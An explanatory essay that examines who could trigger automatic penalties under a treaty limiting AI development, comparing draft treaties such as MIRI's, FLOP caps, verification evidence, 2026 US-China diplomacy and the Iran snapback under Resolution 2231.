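# Who should hold the authority to trigger automatic penalties in an AI agreement

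## What a trigger is and the two ways it can fail

An international agreement that limits the development of artificial intelligence (AI) needs a way to respond to cheating. One option is an automatic penalty, which the parties define in advance and which takes effect without a new decision to impose it. The trigger is the act, finding, vote or measurement that sets off the penalty.

Suppose that a dozen countries have agreed not to train AI systems above a certain size. One of them announces that a rival is running a forbidden training run in a data centre. Satellite pictures show new cooling equipment, and a former engineer on the project has backed the claim. The rival replies that the building is full of AI chips, but they are running an existing, permitted model for customers. The pictures fit both accounts. Under the agreement, a violator loses its supply of advanced chips, so the agreement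 has to specify who decides whether deliveries stop.

### From suspicion to penalty

The path from the announcement to a halt in deliveries has five steps:

1. Someone accuses, by putting the suspicion on record and asking for an answer.
2. Someone establishes the facts: what the chips in the desert computed, and for how long.
3. Someone judges whether those facts amount to a serious violation, as against a late report or nothing at all.
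4. Someone starts the penalty.
5. Someone stops or reverses it, because the violator has given way or the accusation has collapsed.

A treaty can give each step of enforcement to a different actor. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects and reports, and the United Nations Security Council may then impose sanctions, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes. A draft AI treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would leave the judging to an Executive Council. Security Council Resolution 2231 let any single participant in the Iran nuclear deal start a snapback, in which sanctions lifted under a deal return by a procedure fixed in that deal.

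Most technical work on AI agreements concerns how to establish the facts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) defines verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party more confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. It treats enforcement as a separate component of an agreement. Judging the facts is also separate from verifying them. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out that even robust proof that a model took fewer than a given number of operations does not show that the limit corresponds to the danger it is meant to address. A harmless run could exceed the limit by two per cent while an alarming one stays just below it.

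A rival might refuse to let inspectors into a data centre. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty could presume a violation from the refusal, as nuclear non-proliferation practice does, or make the refusal a procedural violation in its own right. It is much easier to establish whether inspectors were let in than what the chips inside were computing.

Four main candidates could hold the trigger. The first is any single party, so that a formal complaint from one government is enough. The second is a verification body, an international organisation that collects evidence on whether parties keep an agreement, and its finding would trigger the penalty. The third is the parties jointly, acting by supermajority, which is a required share of votes above one half, such as two thirds. The fourth is a technical tripwire, which starts the penalty when a measured quantity, such as the computation used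 in a training run, passes a set limit, without a decision by any person or institution.

These options differ in which of the five steps they combine. When one party can trigger alone, accusing and starting the penalty become the same act, and the accuser judges its own case. A tripwire combines finding the facts with starting the penalty. Nobody judges the particular case, because the parties did all their judging when they chose the number. A vote of the parties keeps the steps separate but lets governments weigh their alliances along with the evidence. Under a reverse vote, the penalty goes ahead unless enough members vote to stop it, so its opponents, rather than its supporters, must assemble a majority.

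### Wrongful and blocked triggers

A wrongful trigger is a penalty set off in bad faith or by mistake when there was no serious violation. In the desert case, the rival loses its chips whether the accuser knows the building serves customers and wants to hurt a commercial competitor, or its analysts have misread the satellite pictures.

The opposite failure is a blocked trigger, where a serious violation has occurred but someone is able to stop the penalty from starting. The most obvious way is a veto, which lets one member stop a decision alone. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) draws this lesson from the nuclear regime, where states with Security Council vetoes can shield themselves or their allies from referral and sanctions. An ally on the governing council can also block the penalty less openly, by requesting more reports until the training run is over. A run that nobody detects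 is a failure of verification, which no choice of trigger holder can fix by itself. But if a meter is the trigger, an accused state that stops the meter from detecting the violation has blocked the penalty just as a veto would.

Reducing one kind of failure makes the other more likely, because every safeguard against wrongful penalties also protects violators. If three governments must consent before deliveries stop, a single government making an accusation in bad faith can't stop them, but a guilty state can escape the penalty by persuading just one of the three to refuse. A higher standard of proof reduces honest mistakes, but also makes it harder to penalize violators who hide their work well. A waiting period gives an innocent country time to open its building to inspectors, though a guilty one could use that time to finish the prohibited work. Loosening any of these rules has the opposite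 effects.

This trade-off tends to hold, but better evidence can reduce both failures at once by making true accusations easier to prove and false ones easier to refute. The trade-off is most severe when the evidence is ambiguous, which is likely to happen often with AI.

The two errors also have different consequences. Baker and colleagues argue that states may refuse to limit their own AI development if they cannot trust others to do the same, because one-sided restraint could leave them at a strategic disadvantage. States lose that trust when they see a trigger being blocked. A wrongful trigger gives the penalized state a reason to leave the agreement, and leaving can be easy. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* cites North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT in 2003 as a sign of how fragile voluntary regimes are.

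### Why the evidence would concern chips

Developers train an AI model by running an enormous number of calculations that adjust the model's internal numbers, its parameters, until its output fits the training data. The count of these calculations is in floating-point operations, or FLOP. For language models a common rule of thumb multiplies the number of parameters by the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training text, and the result by six. A model with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens thus takes

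6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

That would fall just under an illustrative limit of 10²⁶ FLOP. A FLOP limit caps the size of a training run. Size is only a rough proxy for how capable the resulting system might be, because better methods get more capability out of the same number of operations.

Specialists use the word compute both for this amount of calculation and for the hardware that performs it. One Nvidia H100 chip performs at most about 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, and the capacity of one such chip, called an H100-equivalent, is a convenient unit for comparing data centres. If a training run achieves 40% of that peak, ten thousand chips need about 290 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. Forty thousand chips need about 73 days, so a three-month hearing would end too late to stop them. A monitor who knows how many chips a building holds and how long they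 have been running can calculate the most training that could have taken place there.

Chips are also well suited to inspection because they are hard to hide in large numbers. Tens of thousands of them fill a large building and use a lot of electricity, whereas code and data can cross a border unseen on a small drive. Baker and colleagues study only the use of thousands of AI chips for several months, a scope that would let states regulate the most advanced development without intruding on smaller work.

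Knowing the ceiling does not settle the desert dispute, though, because chips that serve customers also run at heavy load around the clock. Baker and colleagues argue that inspectors must confirm both that the country has declared its uses of large-scale compute accurately and that it has no undeclared uses, whether in a known data centre or a hidden one. They propose six largely independent layers of evidence: security features inside the chips, taps on the network between them, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

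Many of these technologies do not exist yet or have not been seriously tested. Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get around the chip-based and sensor-based layers until research makes substantial progress. The three layers that rely on people could offer some assurance with little preparation, but their effectiveness is unclear, and outsiders find intelligence hard to check. An agreement signed in the next year or two would probably depend on that kind of evidence. Because one government holds it and another can dismiss it as fabrication, it is a poor basis for any trigger that needs undisputed facts.

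### Penalties that parties can fix in advance

The most obvious penalty is the one in the example, a ban on exporting AI chips to the violator. Parties could also withdraw shared benefits. Under the NPT, members get access to peaceful nuclear technology in return for restraint, and a violator can lose that access. An AI agreement might share models or computing capacity on the same terms. Financial sanctions could freeze the violator's assets or cut its banks off from foreign payments. Milder penalties would suspend rights within the agreement, such as voting or sitting on its council.

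Some proposals build penalties into the hardware. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* lists chips that deactivate themselves at a FLOP cap, along with the revocation of licences to use compute and trade restrictions. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) instead describes an agreement with no built-in enforcement. Secure devices on the chips would show whether each state complies, and the other states would retaliate against a violator as they saw fit, probably by ceasing to comply themselves. Such a deal has no trigger in the sense used here, because each government decides its response case by case.

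The harm a bad trigger does depends on the penalty. An export ban does not affect a training run already under way on chips the country owns, and a large stockpile delays the ban's effect further. A remote shutdown stops the run at once, along with whatever else those chips were doing, so a wrongful shutdown might interrupt the work of hospitals and banks. Baker and colleagues therefore urge caution with verification devices that double as enforcement tools, and suggest that several parties approve any enforcement action. Requiring several approvals lowers the risk of a wrongful shutdown but also makes a rightful one easier to block.

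These penalties are also less automatic than they sound. All of them except the self-deactivating chip depend on customs officers, banks or ministries to carry them out, and a reluctant government can delay them.

An export ban is also a weak penalty between the United States and China because much of it is already in place. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was the most advanced AI chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese orders for it were few, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened the rules again, including for chips that Chinese entities rent in overseas data centres. China can't be deterred by the threat of losing access it has already lost, so Washington would first have to relax some of its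 controls, and it has shown little wish to do so.

### Where diplomacy stands in late 2026

No binding international agreement on AI contains an automatic penalty of this kind. The United States and China, the two countries that matter most for such an agreement, have only begun to talk. AI was up for discussion during President Trump's state visit in May 2026, and Beijing afterwards confirmed plans for a formal dialogue on AI governance, as reported in South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms*. A first session took place in September within the two countries' trade consultations, according to a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

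When Xi Jinping visited the White House later that month, the American summary of the meeting announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named for Trump's preferred term for AI, and a channel for communicating about incidents. The next exchange was due by November. An analysis in War on the Rocks (2026), a security-policy publication, notes that these arrangements lack enforcement and verification mechanisms and do not amount to arms control. It calls them confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other, like the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow.

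The incident channel needs its own threshold, though crossing it would lead to a phone call rather than a penalty. Paul Triolo, a technology-policy consultant, told VOA that both governments would first have to require their AI companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before one country notifies the other.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent had said beforehand that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The announced results were more limited. Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to the state news agency account carried in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer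 China-US relations* (2026). Trump told reporters the next day that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details on what the guardrails would contain, when negotiations would take place or how they would apply.

Bessent announced the most specific result, saying the two presidents had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks included this. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and they have not yet decided which operations count as major military actions, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Until they do, an accuser could not say what the violation was. Trump and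 Xi expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

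## Draft AI agreements of 2025 and 2026

Researchers have drafted penalty clauses for an AI agreement, but diplomats have not begun to negotiate one. The most complete text is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley released in November 2025. It also appeared in July 2026 in the conference proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Its appendix is a treaty of fifteen articles that show who could start or stop a penalty, with notes on precedents and the drafters' reasons. The treaty aims to prevent artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

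The drafters concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. They outline a six-stage path towards one. The United States and China would first make joint declarations, then set up secure channels between officials and notify each other of large training runs. The two countries would discuss limits only in the third stage. The incident channel they announced in September 2026 would belong to the second stage.

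### What the MIRI draft forbids

Article IV of the MIRI draft bars parties from conducting or permitting training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. They must report any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP beforehand, get approval for it and accept monitoring. Smaller runs need no permission. For further training of models that existed before the treaty, the cap is 10²³ FLOP. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 such models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Many of these have been published for anyone to download, so a treaty could no longer stop people from running them.

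The main cap is 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the figure used as an illustration earlier. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the cap. The drafters would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they limit computation and leave a wide margin. They need the margin because better methods reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year, according to an estimate they cite. At that rate, a developer could match DeepSeek-V3 within the cap after about a year, so the draft also restricts research into better methods.

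The chips come under control too. Any connected group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, must sit in a declared and monitored facility. The drafters chose 16 by working out what such a group could do unobserved. In 8-bit arithmetic an H100 runs at about twice its 16-bit speed, so at half of peak performance 16 of them perform

16 × (2 × 10¹⁵) × 0.5 = 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second.

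Someone with a small hidden cluster could cross the reporting threshold of 10²² FLOP undetected in about a week, but would need about two years to reach the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP.

Under Article II, if a state develops AI without authorisation and beyond the Article IV limits, the other parties are to assume that it aims to create superintelligence. This presumption affects every later step. An accuser does not have to prove intent, which outsiders could hardly ever do. But the presumption also covers a harmless training run that exceeds the limits by two per cent. That run would be presumed to have the same aim as a secret project a hundred times larger, and only the good sense of whoever responds would ensure that the two are treated differently.

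### A complaint against a member of the Council

Suppose China suspects that a data centre in Nevada is training a model above the cap. Under Article XI of the MIRI draft, China notifies the United States and sends copies to the Executive Council, which governs the agreement, and to the head of the Coalition Technical Body, which verifies compliance. The United States has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The drafters modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention but halved its ten-day limit for a reply.

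If Beijing is not satisfied with the explanation, it can ask the Council for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. It can also request one at the outset under Article X if it has credible information. Once the Council approves, the United States must open the building within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials from another party may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave. Both governments must have approved the inspectors, and no country has to accept more than 20 such visits a year. The Council then decides whether there was a violation. If it finds one, it may require more monitoring, make the violator give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend the forcible measures of Article XII.

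The Council chooses among these measures only after its finding. The treaty does not specify what the sanctions are or require any party to apply them, so even if every step goes smoothly, the case ends in the kind of negotiation that an automatic penalty is supposed to avoid.

None of the deadlines binds the Council, which can take as long as it likes over both the inspection and the finding. Even if it acted on the day the American explanation arrived, the inspectors might not get in until the sixth day. Ten thousand H100s running at 40% of their 16-bit peak would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days, so a forbidden run could be over before anyone had looked at it. This delay is less serious because the drafters set the cap below the size at which they expect danger, which leaves time for the procedure. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take the same chips a hundred times as long.

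Article III creates a harder problem because the Council begins with two members, the United States and China, and all its "proactive" decisions require consensus. Article X applies the same rule to challenge inspections. The United States would therefore have to vote for an inspection of its own data centre and later for a finding that it had broken the agreement. It could refuse at either point, or delay the process before then by rejecting the inspectors.

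The draft does not define "proactive", so a lawyer for Beijing could argue that a finding of violation only reacts to what another country has done. That argument would not help much, because the text offers no other voting rule for findings, and in a body of two members a majority is the same as consensus. Excluding the accused from the vote would not solve the problem either, since the accuser would then decide alone.

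Other countries have no vote. A complaint against India, for example, succeeds if the United States and China agree and fails if either objects. This gives India fairly good protection against a wrongful trigger, because an accuser acting in bad faith would have to persuade its main rival. A guilty state with a friend on the Council is even better protected, because the friend can block the complaint. The Council can admit new members, but because it decides by consensus, each new member would add another veto.

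A simple condition shows what the veto does to deterrence. Let G be what a state expects to gain by cheating, p the chance that others detect it, q the chance that the penalty starts once they have, and L what the penalty would cost. The threat deters only if

p × q × L > G.

Most work on verification aims to raise p. For a Council member facing a complaint under Article XI, q is close to zero, so better inspections and harsher sanctions make little difference. Any deterrent for the two most important parties has to come from other provisions of the treaty.

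### Acting alone under Article XII

Article XII of the MIRI draft allows any party to take "Protective Actions" without the Council if it has "credible evidence" that someone is pursuing superintelligence in breach of the treaty, or is about to. These actions include sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. They must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies or when time is short, a state must first try milder means such as trade or asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council.

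In effect, any single party can trigger action, because it judges for itself whether its evidence is credible and whether there is time for sanctions. It must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, but it does not have to publish its evidence.

Technical experts could not fully settle what counts as credible either. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* describes the nuclear test ban talks of early 1963, when Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Inspections mattered because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. Each number reflected how much doubt a government was politically willing to accept rather than a technical expert's judgement, and the treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests. A state with ambiguous pictures of a data centre would also have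 to decide how much doubt to accept, but Article XII lets it make that decision for everyone.

The two Council members, the United States and China, would also have much better evidence than the other parties. The technical body must give them everything it collects, unfiltered, while any other party with a complaint receives only what the Council considers appropriate. Brazil, for example, formally has the same right to act, but in practice it would depend on its own intelligence services or on a tip from the United States or China.

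Article XII bars states from using Protective Actions as a pretext for seizing territory or changing a regime, and the Council reviews every action afterwards. If the Council finds that an action was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly aimed, it can respond as it would to any other violation. This review is a real check on most countries. For example, if India sabotaged a Pakistani data centre on thin evidence, the United States and China could jointly condemn it and call for sanctions.

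The check fails when the state that acted is a Council member. If American hackers disabled a Chinese data centre, a ruling against the United States would need an American vote. China could use the review to demand reasons in public, which may somewhat damage the United States' reputation, but it could not obtain a ruling.

A deadlocked review also weakens the treaty's promise not to retaliate. Under Article XII, the parties agree not to answer "measured" Protective Actions with reprisals or sanctions. If the Council cannot agree on whether an action was measured, the target will judge for itself, and a government that has just lost a data centre to foreign missiles will probably decide that it was not.

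The text treats sanctions as steps that come before Protective Actions, so neither the review nor the promise against reprisals clearly covers them. If a state cut off chip exports on a pretext, it would face no review unless its target filed a complaint. Even a state with good reason to cut off exports would have no protection against counter-sanctions, although it would have that protection if it seized the chips by force. The parties would have to rewrite these clauses if they wanted to rely mainly on economic penalties.

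The acting state also has considerable control over when Protective Actions end. They end when the coalition certifies that the dangerous activity has ceased, when the violator verifiably gives up or destroys the hardware, or when the acting state announces that the threat has passed. A Council member that wanted to continue could presumably veto the certification.

The drafters defend this article by arguing that states would act anyway, since no agreement can stop a government from doing what it thinks its security requires. They cite Stuxnet, the cyberweapon reportedly built by the United States and Israel that destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Similar treaties often leave such threats unspoken, but the drafters think stating the conditions openly makes the threat more effective and misuse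 harder. They also hope the complaint procedure will be fast enough for parties to wait for a ruling before they strike.

A dispute between the two Council members may never produce a ruling, because either can block the procedure. Their other option is a right that either can abuse. Since the procedure offers so little, they would be tempted to exercise the right without trying the procedure first.

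### Powers of the technical body

The MIRI draft gives the Coalition Technical Body something closer to its own trigger over training runs that developers have declared. Before a run above 10²² FLOP begins, the developer must give the body's staff access to its code and data, and inspectors from the United States and China must then approve the run in writing at the facility. Either may refuse, so disagreement here stops the training instead of the penalty.

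If monitoring later reveals worrying abilities or behaviour, the body can order a pause to that run, or to a whole class of runs, until it considers them safe. It does not have to show that anyone broke a rule, so it can order a pause even when a company has complied with everything. The power is useful against accidents but does little about cheating, because the body cannot pause a run that a state never declared.

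The technical body is also less independent than it looks. Each Council member can veto its decisions, so the United States could overturn a pause that hurt an American company. The body's Director-General serves four years and can serve a second term if the Council agrees. A Director-General who wanted reappointment would need to stay on good terms with both governments.

In an emergency, where inaction would pose a security risk, the Director-General can also immediately change the FLOP limits, the size of the chip clusters under control and the boundaries of forbidden research. The changes lapse after 30 days unless the Council approves them. They alter what counts as a violation, though they don't directly penalise anyone. If the Director-General lowered the cap to 5 × 10²³ FLOP, an approved run on its way to 8 × 10²³ would breach the cap if it continued, and its owner would then be presumed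 to want superintelligence. The text leaves unclear whether a Council member could use its general veto within the 30 days, which would let a single member end an emergency change by objecting.

### Two members or fifteen

The MIRI draft gives so much authority to two governments because most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, and no limit would work without both countries. It estimates that an American pause on its own might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. It also expects powerful states to join only if membership serves their security, and it favors a small membership so that the rules can be changed quickly. Requiring consensus prevents either country from relaxing the limits alone when its companies complain, but it also lets either country block a penalty.

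*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. Much of the treaty's wording is identical to the previous draft's, but its Council is larger and votes by majority.

| Decision | MIRI draft | If Anyone Builds It |
|---|---|---|
| Who sits on the Council | United States and China at first | Five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states |
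| Challenge inspection | Consensus | Majority |
| Finding of a violation | Consensus | Majority |
| Run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | US and Chinese inspectors approve in writing | International agency reviews; no answer within 30 days counts as approval |
| Keeping an emergency change after 30 days | Consensus | Majority |
| Protective Actions | Any party | Any party |

With all fifteen members present, eight votes are enough to approve an inspection or a finding, and an accused great power has only one. A government making a false accusation would need seven others to support it. Decisions need a quorum of ten, so an accused country could still block any vote if it and five allies stayed away.

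The larger Council also makes the review of Protective Actions meaningful, since a majority could condemn an American or Chinese strike. But the Council can only call for sanctions, which the other members would have to impose on one of the world's two largest economies at their own expense. If Anyone Builds It presents the text as an illustration by people who are not policymakers or well versed in international law. The text's main difficulty is political, because Washington and Beijing have good reason to prefer the version under which no one can rule against them.

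The MIRI researchers discuss an objection to their own plan that affects how fast a trigger has to be. The plan leaves AI chips in existence, so a country that openly broke the agreement might need little time to build something dangerous. If the parties dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding could take a decade, and a slow Council would do far less harm. The researchers chose the milder plan to preserve the benefits of existing AI. They rely on strong verification and the political will to enforce the rules, but parties agree on automatic penalties largely because they doubt that this political will would exist when needed.

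A state may withdraw with twelve months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, but it must first hand over or disable its larger chip clusters and remains exposed to Protective Actions afterwards. The drafters admit that this is hard to enforce, since sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons after it left the NPT. For parties that want more certainty, they mention devices that would let American and Chinese officials shut off each other's clusters.

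### A pause decided by safety institutes

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would give experts the authority to pause AI development. The Existential Risk Observatory first proposed it in *Time* magazine, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) develops the idea. Above a certain amount of training computation, developers would have to undergo audits of their models, information security and internal governance. An international network of AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable, including the risk of losing control of an AI system, as the Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!* explains.

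The condition that gives the treaty its name is a judgment about whether a risk is unacceptable. This avoids one weakness of a pure FLOP cap, because auditors can let a large harmless model through and stop a dangerous one. It also gives a government accused of bias or favouritism more to argue about, since "unacceptable" has no unit of measurement.

The network's voting rule would determine how easily anyone could misuse or block such a pause. If every institute had to agree, the one in the developer's home country could block the pause to protect a national champion. If one institute were enough, an institute under pressure from its own government could halt a foreign competitor by finding its model too risky. Requiring a majority would reduce both dangers, provided that the institutes were independent of their governments. Like the pause in the MIRI draft, this one responds to danger rather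 than cheating. Who would penalize a developer that ignored the pause is a separate question.

### How much a penalty has to deter

*Proving the Negative* examines a less demanding hypothetical bargain. The United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation, and an undeclared or unmonitored run of that size would be a violation. Both could keep building larger models, but not without notice. An accuser would need to show only that a run was above the threshold and undeclared, not that it was dangerous.

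Even under this limited arrangement, any accuser would face a difficulty, because more intrusive checks reveal more of a country's secrets, while limits on the checks leave more doubt about compliance. Better data analysis helps detect violations but also lets a rival infer things it was never meant to learn. Opponents at home can then use the remaining doubt to demand more inspection. The MIRI draft's 20 challenge inspections a year would lead to the same cycle. A government could refuse one to hide a violation or to protect a military secret, and outsiders could not tell which.

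Analysts disagree about whether states would want to cheat at all. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for the United States and for China. Their second article, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, adds that governments can constrain how companies develop and deploy such systems in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits.

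This is a claim about G, the gain from cheating in the condition above. A talk on the MIRI proposal, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, gives one reason why G might be small or even negative. Nuclear weapons give a country an advantage over its opponents, but a superintelligence it cannot control would kill its own people as well as theirs. A government that believed this would keep the agreement without any threat of penalties. The penalty would then matter mainly for reckless companies and for governments that disagreed about the danger.

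*Proving the Negative* also considers the opposite possibility, that a large enough lead in AI might give a country a lasting and decisive advantage. The leader would then have little reason to accept even monitoring, and no ordinary trade sanction would outweigh that advantage. The MIRI drafters insist on keeping force available with this case in mind, because they expect some governments to believe, wrongly in the drafters' view, that superintelligence would benefit them.

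Governments cannot know which of these beliefs their rivals hold. Even a country content to stop would want assurance that a penalty could start against a rival that was not. Article XII is the only part of the MIRI draft that gives the United States and China that assurance about each other.

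## Iran and Resolution 2231: any single party can start the penalty

Governments have tried a penalty that one party can start alone, though with sanctions instead of military strikes. In July 2015 Iran reached a nuclear deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, including 15-year caps on uranium enrichment (3.67%) and on its enriched uranium stockpile (300 kilograms). In return, the United Nations, the European Union and the United States lifted sanctions. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015) endorsed the deal and set up the snapback, a procedure for restoring the UN sanctions if Iran broke the deal.

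The six powers wanted a snapback because any of the Council's five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto new sanctions. If Iran cheated, a single friendly member could have blocked them. Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, explains in Just Security's *What You Need to Know About Iran Sanctions Snap Back* (2025) that the negotiators wanted a way around that veto for as long as the resolution lasted, until October 2025.

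### Sixty-five days from complaint to sanctions

The procedure starts inside the deal and ends in the Security Council:

1. A participant that thinks Iran is breaking the deal complains to the Joint Commission, on which all participants sit. The Commission has 15 days to settle the matter.
2. Any participant can then take the complaint to the foreign ministers, who have another 15 days. Alongside this step, or in place of it, either side can ask for the opinion of a three-member Advisory Board. Each side appoints one member, and the third is independent. The opinion binds nobody.
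3. The Joint Commission considers the opinion for up to five days.
4. If the complaining state is still dissatisfied and regards the problem as "significant non-performance", it can stop keeping its own commitments, notify the Security Council, or do both.
5. Within 30 days of the notification, the Council must vote on a draft resolution that would continue the sanctions relief. If no member has proposed a draft after ten days, the Council's president must do so.
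6. Unless the Council adopts that draft, six sanctions resolutions from 2006 to 2010 apply again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.

The stages inside the deal take at most 35 days and the Council stage takes 30, so a determined accuser can restore the sanctions in 65 days. Iran cannot prolong the early stages, because extending them requires consensus and the accuser can refuse. This is fast by diplomatic standards, but in the same 65 days a developer with forty thousand H100 chips would get almost nine-tenths of the way to 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take it about 73 days to reach.

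No neutral body has to establish that Iran did anything wrong. The resolution requires only that the notifying state "believes" there is significant non-performance. The IAEA reports to the Council on Iran's compliance, but the Council does not have to wait for such a report or agree with it. The Council expresses an intention to consider the views of the Advisory Board and the states involved, but this commits it to very little.

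The accuser can also call off the penalty by telling the Council within the 30 days that the problem is resolved, in which case sanctions relief continues. Once the sanctions are back, only a new Council decision can lift them, and an accuser with a permanent seat can veto every such decision.

Iran's one protection was that triggering the snapback would damage the accuser's own interests. All six resolutions return together, however small the breach, and Iran stated in 2015 that it would treat their return as grounds to stop keeping the deal. A participant that used the snapback over a small violation would probably lose the limits on Iran's programme altogether. This risk discourages justified accusations as well as frivolous ones, and it does not restrain a government that wants the deal to collapse.

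Companies got firmer protection than Iran did. The restored sanctions do not apply retroactively to contracts that firms signed while sanctions relief was in force, provided the deal permitted the business.

### How the veto changed sides

Under the snapback in Resolution 2231, those who want to prevent sanctions must get a resolution through the Council, which takes at least nine of its fifteen votes and no veto. Ordinarily, those who want to impose sanctions must do so. Sievers and Daws (2020), in *Action initiated by three European countries on Iran's nuclear programme brings attention*, a commentary on Council procedure, call the arrangement a mirror image of an ordinary sanctions vote.

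| | Ordinary sanctions vote | Vote under Resolution 2231 |
|---|---|---|
| Question before the Council | Shall sanctions start? | Shall the relief continue? |
| Nine votes in favour, no veto | Sanctions start | Relief continues |
| A permanent member votes against | No sanctions | Sanctions return |
| Fewer than nine votes in favour | No sanctions | Sanctions return |
| No vote takes place | No sanctions | Sanctions return |

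Russia could protect Iran from an ordinary sanctions resolution by vetoing it. Under the snapback, the Council votes on a draft to keep sanctions lifted, so a Russian veto would bring them back. France could notify the Council and then veto the draft, restoring the sanctions even if the other fourteen members disagreed. On paper, a permanent member acting in bad faith could do this without evidence or allies.

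Germany's position is weaker because it has no permanent seat. It can start the 30 days, but the relief survives if nine members vote to keep it and no permanent member vetoes. Only the five permanent members were certain to be able both to start the process and to bring the penalty into force. The European Union's deficit rules and the World Trade Organization also use reverse votes. At the World Trade Organization, an accuser can hold out alone against all the other members, but only after a panel has upheld its complaint.

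Russia and China gave up their veto only over a snapback penalty against Iran, which could never be used against a permanent member. Under the resolution, the deal also sets no precedent for any other state. An AI agreement would require the United States and China to accept the same rule for penalties against themselves. That is a much larger concession, and their votes in 2015 are not evidence that they would make it.

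### The American attempt of August 2020

Any "JCPOA participant State" may notify the Council. The drafters did not specify what happens when a participant leaves. In May 2018 President Trump announced that the United States was ending its participation, and he restored American sanctions. From July 2019 Iran in turn exceeded the deal's limits, as the IAEA verified. France, Germany and the United Kingdom (the E3) took their complaint to the Joint Commission in January 2020. The participants then extended the Commission's time limit without setting a new one, because the Europeans were trying to save the deal.

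The United States wanted to keep a UN embargo on arms sales to and from Iran that was due to expire on 18 October 2020, and on 14 August it asked the Security Council to extend the embargo indefinitely. Only the Dominican Republic supported the American draft, while Russia and China voted against it and the other eleven members abstained, according to *Behind the Snapback Debate at the UN*, an analysis for the International Crisis Group (Gowan, Pradhan and Rafati, 2020). Six days later, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo notified the Council of significant non-performance by Iran.

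In *Letter dated 21 August 2020 from the Permanent Representative*, Craft (2020), the American ambassador to the United Nations, based the claim on the wording of Resolution 2231. Paragraph 10 lists the "JCPOA participants" by name, including the United States. Paragraph 11 gives any "JCPOA participant State" the right to notify, and the added word "State" excludes the European Union. Craft argued that the drafters had evidently considered who should hold the right and could have restricted it to current participants if they had wanted to.

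She also argued that the deal was a political arrangement that any participant could leave without breaking international law, whereas the resolution was binding and only the Council could change it. In her view, leaving the deal therefore had no effect on American rights under the resolution. Others objected that a state in breach of its obligations loses the matching rights. She replied that the United States had broken no legal obligation, and that Iran was still enjoying the benefits of the resolution while violating its restrictions on arms transfers.

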